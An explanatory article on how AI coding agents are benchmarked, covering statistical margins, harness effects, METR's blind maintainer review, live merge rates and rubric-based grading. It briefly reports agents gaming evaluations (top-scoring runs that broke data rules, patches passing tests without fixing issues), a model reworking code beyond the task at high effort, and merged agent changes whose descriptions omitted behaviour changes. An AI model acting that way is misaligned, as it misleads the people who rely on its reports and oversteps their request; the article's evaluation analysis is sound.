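Reporting the best of several runs as though it were the only one is harder to defend. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing a run after seeing the results, because this makes luck look like ability. Choosing the highest-scoring run can also mean choosing one that cheated. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the rules on which data the program could use, including the seven runs with the highest scores.

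### Comparing models on the same tasks

Suppose model A passes 82% of 500 tasks and model B passes 80%. If each had taken its own random set of tasks, the two-point gap would have a margin of about 4.9 points. When both take the same tasks, the ones that both pass or both fail tell us nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. With b tasks that only A passes and c that only B passes, the standard error of the gap is

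√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If A passes 30 tasks that B fails, and B passes 20 that A fails, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points and the margin falls to 2.8. The two-point lead is still within that margin, but a three-point lead might not be.

Pairing helps because tasks differ in difficulty much more than models differ in ability. Dan and colleagues ran each of three models in three harnesses on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. A paired comparison removes the variation due to the task. Readers can make one only if the evaluator publishes results for each task, and many leaderboards show only totals.

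### Changing only the harness

In early experiments, the choice of harness had a large effect on scores. Brand and Denain reported in 2025 that DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% on Verified with their tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a harness called Agentless. Some models often failed to call the tools correctly. Some harnesses also generated several solutions before choosing one, so the scores partly reflected the number of attempts. In a later newsletter, Epoch AI still found differences between harnesses of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and called the harness the most important choice in setting up the test.

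In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that most of this work lacked. In the median comparison on the 45 hardest Verified tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness also changed 13%.

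They also ran four of the models on most of the other Verified tasks. In eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses, they could rule out a difference of more than five points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

Some pairings of model and harness worked badly. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not resume answers that hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. Dan and colleagues found the same pattern on Pro. The harness barely affected GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, but the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

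The older and newer results differ partly because current models cope with unfamiliar tools better than those of early 2025 did, and partly because some of the large gaps came from faulty connections between harness and benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. For a recent model in a well-maintained harness, it is reasonable to expect an effect of a few points, with occasional large exceptions that nobody can predict from another model's results.

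Token use varies more than scores do. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks with two models. Pass rates differed by at most eight points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with only 50 tasks, while one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

### Reasoning effort and limits

Models usually score higher at higher effort settings. On FrontierBench, Claude Opus 5 averaged 25% at low effort, 39% at high and 44.4% at the next setting, "xhigh". It scored 43% at the maximum setting, but Anthropic considers this drop within the noise. The difference between low and xhigh is larger than most differences between competing models, so a score is hard to interpret unless the effort setting is reported with it.

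FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks made by the company Cognition, is an exception. It combines hidden tests with a rubric that deducts points for unnecessary changes. On the 100 hardest tasks, Opus 5 scored best at medium effort, with 53.4%, and its scores declined above high effort. Anthropic explains that at those settings the model tended to rework code outside the task. The Decoder describes a case in which Opus 5 changed one character at low effort, but at xhigh also reworked 34 lines of surrounding code.

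When Anthropic added a short instruction to stay within the task, the model recovered on most of the affected tasks. The decline therefore reflects how Opus 5 interprets a request more than whether it can find the fix. It still matters to anyone who uses the model at high effort without that instruction, and Anthropic left it out of the official scores.

According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the company runs each model five times at every effort setting and publishes the average from the best setting. This prevents a poor default setting from lowering a model's score. But it compares models at different costs, and choosing the highest average still favors lucky results, though less than choosing the best single run would.

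Limits on time and length can also decide whether an attempt succeeds. Vats and Golev stopped every attempt after 15 minutes, and with one of their models, ten of OpenCode's 50 attempts failed because they ran out of time. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful one, so a tight limit will mostly cut off attempts that were already going badly. Neither team varied the limit alone, so their results don't show how many of those attempts would have succeeded with more time.

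A commercial model's score can also include another model's work. During Anthropic's FrontierBench runs, safety filters flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 in 26% of attempts and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable's score of 33.7% therefore partly reflects the work of Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7% by itself.

### Changing only the machine

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of computing resources, with the same model, harness and tasks. The score was six points higher with no resource cap than at the strictest level, where the system shut down any attempt that exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, even briefly.

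As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, fewer attempts crashed but the score hardly changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost four points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points. The agents were now solving tasks in ways that a smaller machine did not permit. For example, in a statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries, which exhausts a small machine's memory before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

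SWE-bench tasks need fewer computing resources. Providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 of them, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they did not measure the effect.

### One common harness or each model's best

Evaluators disagree about whether to run all models in one harness or each in the one that suits it best. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the DeepSWE benchmark runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, while Terminal-Bench lists results from neutral harnesses as well as companies' own. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page shows scores from several harnesses in one chart.

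SWE Atlas tested models both in their makers' harnesses and in a shared one, mini-SWE-agent. In their makers' harnesses, GPT-5.4 scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 41.9%. In mini-SWE-agent, Opus led by 38.9% to 38.0%. Both gaps are within the margin of error, so the reversal is not evidence that either model is better. Both models scored a few points higher in their makers' harnesses, and a buyer of those products would get that benefit.

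A common harness prevents one company's better tools from being mistaken for a better model, but no harness is neutral. Over ten runs per model, Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 63.5% to 31.4% in Bjarnason and colleagues' own minimal harness. With the same number of runs in R2E-Gym, the harness in which DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it, the two were nearly level at 34.9% and 34.4%.

A company building its own agent should look at common-harness scores, preferably from two or more harnesses. Someone choosing a finished product should look at that product's score, at a similar cost per task. Both need to know the set-up. *Position* (2026) asks leaderboards to require the harness version, the dataset version and an identifier for the computing environment with every entry.

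### Which gaps to trust

Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below three percentage points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. The evidence on harnesses supports a stricter rule for leaderboards that mix harnesses. The thresholds below are for two models that score around 80% with one run each. The first applies if their results differ on about a tenth of the tasks, and the third includes roughly five extra points for differences in harness or machine.

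| Conditions | Smallest gap that supports a ranking |
|---|---|
| Same 500 tasks and settings, results available task by task | About 3 points |
| Same 500 tasks and settings, totals only | About 5 points |
| Same 500 tasks, different harnesses or machines | About 10 points |
| Same 50 tasks and settings, totals only | About 16 points |

Even a ten-point gap is unreliable if one model ran in a harness that did not suit it, so a large and surprising gap needs to be confirmed in a second harness before anyone relies on it. By these standards, GPT-5.4's 14-point lead over GLM 5 in SWE Atlas, where both models ran in mini-SWE-agent, is probably real. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 53.4% to 47.5% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks, but that gap is too small to rank them, given so few tasks and a leaderboard that mixes harnesses and effort settings.

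## Blind review by project maintainers

Even a precise pass rate doesn't show whether a project would accept the code. In March 2026 Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with maintainers' decisions in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. They asked maintainers to review patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, without telling them which came from models and which from people.

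### The METR study

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of Verified's 500 tasks. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. The patches came from earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

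METR put each patch in a private copy of the project, restored to its historical state. The maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would a real pull request. They accepted the patch or asked for changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. Maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made their later verdicts harsher or more lenient.

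The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches without knowing what they were. The projects had merged every one of these, yet the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore made 68% the top of its scale:

normalised score = share of tasks on which maintainers accept the patch / 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test-based score needs no adjustment because every gold patch passes the tests.

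On average, the five models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests (standard error 2.7), or 34.9 points lower without the normalisation. METR's counts imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 21%, or 31% after normalisation. The maintainers therefore rejected roughly 63% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 32% of the human patches. Extra tests had rejected between 1% and 27% of passing patches on Verified. Maintainers would be expected to reject more, because they can also object to how the code is written.

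### Why maintainers rejected merged human patches

Some of the 32% is probably ordinary disagreement. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) studied 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities, and found that 15% to 37% of patch revisions drew both positive and negative scores. In one Qt review, the first reviewer fully approved a patch and another blocked it, saying it should cover more. The reviewers argued for five days without agreeing, and a month later the patch's author gave up on it. When the positive and negative scores were equally strong, projects still eventually merged the patch 71% of the time, often after the author had revised it.

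The maintainers in METR's study also judged old work by current standards. A project may have become stricter since it merged a patch, and a later reader may lack the context that made the patch acceptable. For example, someone who had not followed the discussion about scikit-learn's `copy` argument could find deprecating it a strange way to answer a user's question.

METR's design cannot show how much each of these causes contributed. METR had two reviewers for scikit-learn but divided the patches between them. If both had reviewed the same patches, their rate of disagreement would have shown how much of the 32% depended on who reviewed the patch.

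The maintainers rated the human-written gold patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and put about 85% of them at 80% or higher. This suggests around half of the rejected gold patches needed only small changes. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' normalised scores were still about half of their test scores, so strictness about small details does not explain the gap.

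The 68% is a rough figure because it is based on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between 54% and 80%, which would put the normalised gap between about 17 and 30 points. METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject sound patches but never accept unsound ones. Under that assumption, about 55% of the AI patches that passed the tests were good enough to merge. If maintainers also accept 10% of unsound patches, the figure falls to 47%. And if standards have risen, some of the rejected human patches fall short of what the projects now want, and normalising overstates the models' performance. The raw gap of 34.9 points better indicates whether these maintainers would accept a model's patch today, while the normalised gap compares the models' patches with those the projects accepted in the past.

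### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches had core functionality failures, meaning they did not correctly fix the issue. Others fixed the issue but broke something else in the project. The mildest category was code quality, which covered verbose code and departures from the project's conventions.

Tests can easily miss that a change duplicates something a project already has. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request by GitHub's Copilot agent to GitButler, a program for managing code changes. The program kept looking up the same user name and email address, so Copilot added a service that stored them for 30 seconds, changing 188 lines across five files. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a way to store such results. Copilot's own test only checked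 that a second request used the stored value.

The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, up from 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. On many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, they rejected Opus 4's patch for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

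Test scores rose faster than maintainer acceptance, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5 this is weak evidence that the gap was widening. It also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the trend ran the other way:

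| Project | Reviewers | Normalised gap in points (standard error) | Extra yearly rise in test scores, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

All three projects show a gap, which is good evidence that it is real, but its size is much less certain. The gap in pytest is more than twice the one in scikit-learn, and because pytest had only one reviewer, the difference could reflect either the project's standards or the reviewer's. METR calculated its standard errors as if each patch were independent evidence, although four maintainers made all the decisions. Another four could well have produced an average several points higher or lower.

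The study also stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. In *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an online discussion of METR's trend, one commenter objects that this leaves out a jump in quality that many users noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal program called SwiftTerm, describes a similar change in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026). He writes that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI, and that over the past year the fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right. Both accounts are impressions, but they can't be refuted with METR's data.

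### One attempt and no feedback

The human patches in the study were final versions that developers had been able to revise after comments from the project, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. A maintainer's request for a clearer name or a shorter function counted as a rejection, even though the change might take only a few minutes. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and expects that better instructions would have fixed many of the quality problems. One added instruction had a similar effect for Claude Opus 5 on FrontierCode.

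Other conditions favoured the models. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though projects would normally require them, and removed leftover debugging files from the patches. The maintainers worked without the automatic tests and style checks that projects usually run on every pull request, and knew only that the patches had passed an automated grader. The lack of these checks could have affected the results in either direction.

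METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) suggests how much work a patch may still need after it passes the tests. It used 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib and Hypothesis, partly to explain why developers in a METR trial had worked more slowly with AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read one attempt for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge. All four of those attempts that had passed the maintainers' tests included inadequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. In one attempt, the model correctly wrote a function that applies an operation to every item in a list, but METR estimated that the tests and documentation needed another 30 minutes of work.

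The average estimate for the four passing attempts was 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on the issues. If that estimate is right, the patches would save substantial time even though the acceptance rate was zero. But the reviewers knew that a model had written the code and were not maintainers of the projects. Four patches are also too few to establish a rate, because even if a third of such patches were mergeable, a sample of four could easily contain none. The tasks were also harder than those in the 2026 study, as the human patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17.

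Hiding authorship matters because many developers hold AI-written code to a different standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked survey respondents to rate how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation if it had passed its automatic checks. For changes that restructure existing code, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. The survey always asked about the human version first, so question order may explain part of the difference. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, likewise found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less.

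METR's blinding was imperfect. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, and AI-written code has recognisable patterns. Maintainers might also have remembered a gold patch from when their project merged it. Suspecting that code was AI-written would lower the models' scores, and recognising gold patches would raise the human baseline, so either would make the gap look larger than it is.

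### Patches the tests wrongly failed

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the hidden tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches from 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). This looks hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

But OpenAI had examined only tasks that its model often failed. The audit found about 75 tasks whose tests could reject a working patch, which is 15% of the full 500. METR's sample was small and came from only three projects. It was also not random, because the patches came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 19%. That range includes both OpenAI's 15% and Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks are flawed.

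The two studies also counted different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a good patch, while METR counted only cases where this had happened. If a model wrote a wrong patch for a task with unfair tests, METR would rightly count no error by the tests. METR's maintainers could also have rejected good patches themselves, since they turned down a third of the human-written patches that had already been merged.

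The models failed the tests on about 44% of the tasks. METR's normalised gap would shrink from 24 points to about 22 if maintainers accepted 3.7% of those failed patches, and to about 12 if they accepted 19%. It would come close to zero only if the acceptance rate for human patches were also near the bottom of its plausible range. Strict tests could explain part of the difference between OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the benchmark, but allowing for them is unlikely to reverse METR's main result.

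### Acceptance in live projects

Live projects provide far more data than any staged review. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). But nobody hides the author or assigns tasks at random, and raw acceptance rates vary widely.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, counted 9,428 closed pull requests by agents in 489 popular Python projects. The projects merged 77% of them overall, from 90% for OpenAI's Codex to 38% for Cognition's Devin. Copilot's rate was 69%, but *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) puts it at 45% in another sample. These rates are a poor way to rank agents, because developers use different agents in different projects and for different work.

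In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) show that raw merge rates can be misleading. They studied 349,156 pull requests that change infrastructure code, the files that specify a system's servers, networks and permissions. Projects merged 78.9% of the human pull requests, 76.3% of those openly attributed to an agent, and 87.4% of those submitted under another account, usually a developer's, but with traces of an agent in the code's history.

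Within the same project, however, both kinds of agent work did worse than human work. After adjusting for the size of the change and other factors, the merge rate was 10.4 percentage points lower for openly attributed agent pull requests than for human ones, and 4.0 points lower for other agent pull requests. The raw ranking was different because developers tended to use agents under their own names in projects that merge most of what they receive. Those projects merged 86.2% of human pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

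Qi and colleagues found a much larger gap in five projects that received many pull requests from both agents and people in the first half of 2025. Almost all the agents' pull requests came from Devin.

| Outcome | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author approved it | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

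Much of the overall gap exists because people often merge their own work without anyone's approval. Such merges make up 88% of the human merges in the third row. When Qi and colleagues counted only merges by someone other than the author, the merge rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

The identity of the author may also affect whether anyone approves the work. In the crewAI project, Devin proposed deleting two lines that added the same result to a prompt twice. Its pull request received an automated review but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The code does not explain why reviewers treated the proposals differently, since both deleted the same lines, but one case is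 not enough to establish the reason.

A merge is also weaker evidence of quality than a maintainer's considered verdict. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among agents' pull requests with any recorded review, 57.6% were reviewed only by other agents and 8.1% only by people. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes that were meant to make programs faster. Eighteen did, but nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower, and 14 of the 30 changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. They chose changes that were practical to run, so these rates may not hold for merged work in general.

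Rejections are just as hard to interpret. In Qi and colleagues' wider sample of performance fixes by agents, 61% of rejections had no stated reason. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", or low-value AI output. Projects merged only 0.6% of them, but this is not a general acceptance rate, because the sample includes only work that maintainers had already marked as slop. Maintainers cited failed builds, incorrect fixes and broken project rules, but in 117 cases they objected that the work looked AI-generated, and in 439 cases they gave no reason.

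These differences make it unsafe to compare METR's acceptance rate with one from live projects. A developer who uses an agent can choose a suitable task, discard bad attempts and respond to comments before the project decides. That helps explain how projects can merge 87% of some agents' work when METR's maintainers accepted only about 37% of the patches that passed the tests. Live samples also leave out the projects that have changed their rules most. Zed, which makes a code editor, turned off pull requests for its tool Delta, where developers and agents now review changes together in conversation. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had contributed 570 changes to Delta, none of which would appear in a study of new pull requests.

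## Rubrics, model judges and preference votes

METR's maintainers had to read every patch, and every new model would need another round of reviews. A rubric sets out the criteria for judging in advance, so a program or a model can apply them to any number of patches.

Someone still has to choose the criteria, weight them, decide which ones a patch must meet, and pick the judge. Any of these choices can change which model ranks highest.

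### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose two patches both fix the formatting bug in the Sphinx task. Patch A includes a good test but copies code that the project already has. Patch B reuses the project's code but has no useful test. The weights here are hypothetical and add up to 100 in each scheme.

| Criterion | Patch A | Patch B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects the user's setting | Met | Met | 50 | 50 |
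| Adds a test that fails on the old code | Met | Not met | 30 | 15 |
| Reuses the existing formatting function | Not met | Met | 10 | 30 |
| Leaves unrelated code alone | Met | Met | 10 | 5 |

Patch A wins 90 to 70 with the first weights, but patch B wins 85 to 70 with the second. The patches differ on only two criteria, so the ranking depends on which criterion has the larger weight. If patch A had met every criterion that B met and one more, no positive weights could have put B ahead. Weights therefore matter most when models are good at different things.

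A maintainer might also refuse to merge any patch that duplicates existing code, in which case patch A would fail outright. A benchmark that used only hidden tests would give both patches full marks.

### FrontierCode

Cognition published FrontierCode in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainer marks each grading criterion as a blocker, which a patch must meet to be merged, or a non-blocker, such as readable style. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

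Cognition uses ordinary programs for whatever they can check reliably. Hidden tests check behaviour, and other programs check the project's style rules and limit which files and how many lines a patch may change. One check runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. This catches tests that pass regardless of what the code does, but it is easy to pass, because any test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code.

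For some complex tasks, a model adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording in each patch. This should prevent false failures like those in the pylint task, where a helper function needed one exact name. But the tests then depend partly on a model's judgement, and a careless adaptation could hide a real mistake. For design and readability, a model judge scores the patch, and the score must reach a set threshold. A member of Cognition's team estimated that model judges grade about 60% of the benchmark's roughly 3,000 criteria.

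At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the full set of 150 tasks, at 51.8%. On the 50 hardest it scored 13.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on the other criteria, so the share of patches that pass can be higher than the score. Hyrax's blog post *FrontierCode* (2026) misreads the 13.4% as meaning that maintainers would reject 86.6% of the model's pull requests. If passing patches earned two thirds of the points on average, a score of 13.4% would mean that about 20% of patches had passed.

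The zero rule also makes scores sensitive to mistakes in judging blockers. If a judge wrongly failed each blocker 2% of the time, independently of the others, a sound patch would clear a list of seven blockers 87% of the time (0.98⁷) and a list of ten 82% of the time. The real loss is probably smaller because ordinary programs check many of the blockers. Still, a longer list can lower scores even if the models' work is equally good.

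### When correct behaviour scores zero

One FrontierCode task comes from the C++ project jsonschema. The model has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that adds the prefix "warning:" to warnings and prints them to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. The model must use this function for every warning in the code.

For warnings that run over several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently called the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to standard error. Users see the same text either way, but one of the blockers requires the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, so these patches score zero.

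Cognition defends the criterion by noting that if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still go to the screen. The task also asked for the function to replace every warning message, and a warning of several lines is one message. A careful programmer could have worked out what the maintainer wanted.

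On the other hand, the description doesn't mention messages of several lines, and the harm depends on a future change that may never be made. A reviewer could request the correction in one short comment. The criterion seems to measure a real skill, writing code that others can safely change, but making it a blocker is closer to one maintainer's taste. If it had been a non-blocker worth 10 points out of 100, an otherwise perfect patch would have scored 90. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a second jsonschema maintainer could well have decided differently.

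### Checks on the rubrics

Cognition requires each task's author to check that the rubric is neither too lenient nor too rigid. The author first tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete patch, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for further ways to cheat. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Finally, the author writes four solutions of different quality, meant to score at various points between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric gives better work higher scores.

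An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve a random subset. These checks should catch many loopholes and unfair criteria. But the person who chose the weights also wrote the four calibration solutions, so the calibration mainly confirms that the rubric ranks patches as its author would. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) praises the automatic checks but objects that the setup formally introduces a great deal of subjectivity into the evaluation.

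Cognition's main evidence for the quality of its grading is a figure of 81%, which it describes in two ways in its announcement. It first says that FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-Bench Pro, where a false positive is a false pass. It later says that FrontierCode has 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", and these errors also include false fails.

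The two claims differ considerably. By Datacurve's estimate, Pro's tests accept 8.5% of wrong patches and reject 24% of correct ones. Cutting only the false passes by 81% would lower the first rate to 1.6% and leave the second at 24%, while cutting both by 81% would also lower the second to about 4.6%. The announcement bases the figure on an analysis of agents' attempts, but does not explain who decided which patches were mergeable. If the people who wrote the rubric decided, a low error rate would partly reflect the rubric's match with their own judgment.

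Cognition also has a commercial interest, because it sells Devin, which Epoch AI lists among the harnesses used to run models on the benchmark. An outside group should repeat the error measurement before anyone relies on the 81%, although this interest is not evidence that the grading favours Devin.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Version 1.1 of the benchmark scored any run zero if it was flagged for using the internet unfairly, for example by consulting a page containing the solution. A larger revision followed in October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the revised benchmark's tasks come from 55% more projects, its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For instance, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the model should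 fix both.

| Model | Score on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

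The gap between the highest and lowest scores in the table grew from 10.7 points to 27.8, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Cognition presents the wider spread as an improvement, and it does make rankings less dependent on chance. But the tasks, their size and the criteria all changed together, so the scores can't be used to tell which of these the weaker models struggled with. Some of those models may write working code that fails the additional blockers.

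In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Reviewers often found edge cases that the merged code had missed, and in one case an agent found a security hole in it. These changes make the reference solutions more reliable, but they often set a higher standard than the project applied to its own contributors, so the project might have accepted some patches that receive a failing score.

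### SWE Atlas

SWE Atlas, from Scale AI, uses no weights. It asks models to answer questions about a code base (124 tasks), write tests (90) or restructure code without changing its behaviour (70). Each rubric is a list of yes-or-no questions, on average between 10 and 17 per task. SWE Atlas marks some as "must have", and a model passes only if it meets all of these and any automatic checks. The remaining items, such as whether the model updated the documentation, do not affect the score.

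Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model would pass the restructuring tasks 60% to 80% of the time if only the tests counted. Pass rates on the must-have items were roughly 15 to 40 points lower. Tests can confirm that the program still behaves as before, but a model can pass them and still leave the old functions in place next to the new ones, which defeats the purpose of restructuring.

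All-or-nothing grading discards a lot of information here too. One question concerns SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service that sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. A full answer needs three observations from the running program. GPT-5.4 set up a database, sent four test replies and demonstrated two of the three. It failed the task, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro, which only read the code and never reproduced the problem.

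The judge has little room for opinion because its instructions are to decide whether the patch has the property described in one rubric item, without considering whether that property is desirable. Three independent experts had already reviewed the items, and the team removed any that at least two experts found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

This makes the grading very consistent. When one model graded 510 items five times, it gave the same answer every time on 99.2% of them. To compare different judges, Raghavendra and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

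κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Three judges from different companies had kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 with each other. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest agreement with people's verdicts of the three models tested, with a kappa of 0.88 on 200 items, and became the benchmark's judge.

Even with this much agreement on single items, a judge and a person can still disagree on whether a whole response passes. If patches meet half of the items, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to agreement on 94% of items. If the disagreements were independent, a response that a person would pass on all ten items would pass all ten with the judge only 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). The disagreements probably cluster on a few ambiguous items, which would make the true figure higher.

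### Judges tested against known answers

Researchers can test a model judge by giving it programs they already know to be right or wrong. In an earlier study, judges rejected an average of 41.9% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 60.7% when also asked to explain and fix any fault. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six current models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5. With the same programs and scoring, these models rejected 14.9% and 20.3%, respectively.

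Many of the remaining errors came from wrong labels rather than from the judges. The tests for the programs taken from MBPP never ran their own checks, so any function that loaded without an error counted as correct. Farrag removed programs with doubtful labels, which left 424 labelled correct and 612 labelled faulty. He then examined the 135 programs labelled correct that at least one judge had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix. At least 77 of them were faulty. Some failed only in extreme cases, such as when a number grew too large for Java to store.

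With corrected labels, the judges rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when asked for more. They accepted about 1% of the faulty programs. The correction probably makes the judges look slightly more accurate than they are, because Farrag mainly searched for faults in programs that judges had rejected and so was likely to miss any faulty programs that every judge had accepted.

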